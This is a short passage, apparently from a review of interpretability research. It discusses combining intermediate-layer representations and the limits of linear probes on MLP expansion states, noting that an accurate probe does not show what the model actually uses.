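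*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) selects layers one by one according to how much each adds to what the chosen layers already predict. The combination consistently did better than standard baselines across text, images and other kinds of data. This also suggests that the last layer does not preserve everything useful in an equally readable form, since earlier layers would otherwise have little to add. However, the combined vector is wider than a single layer, so width confounds this comparison too.

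None of these probes shows what the model uses, a limit that *What do your logits know?* (2026) also stresses. This limit is especially important for expansion states, because the model can use them only through W₂. If a probe reads an animal's species from a combination of entries that W₂ maps to zero, that combination has no effect on any later block or on the prediction. An accurate probe on a late expansion state is therefore evidence that the MLP has separated the categories internally, but it does not measure how much the MLP changes the residual stream.
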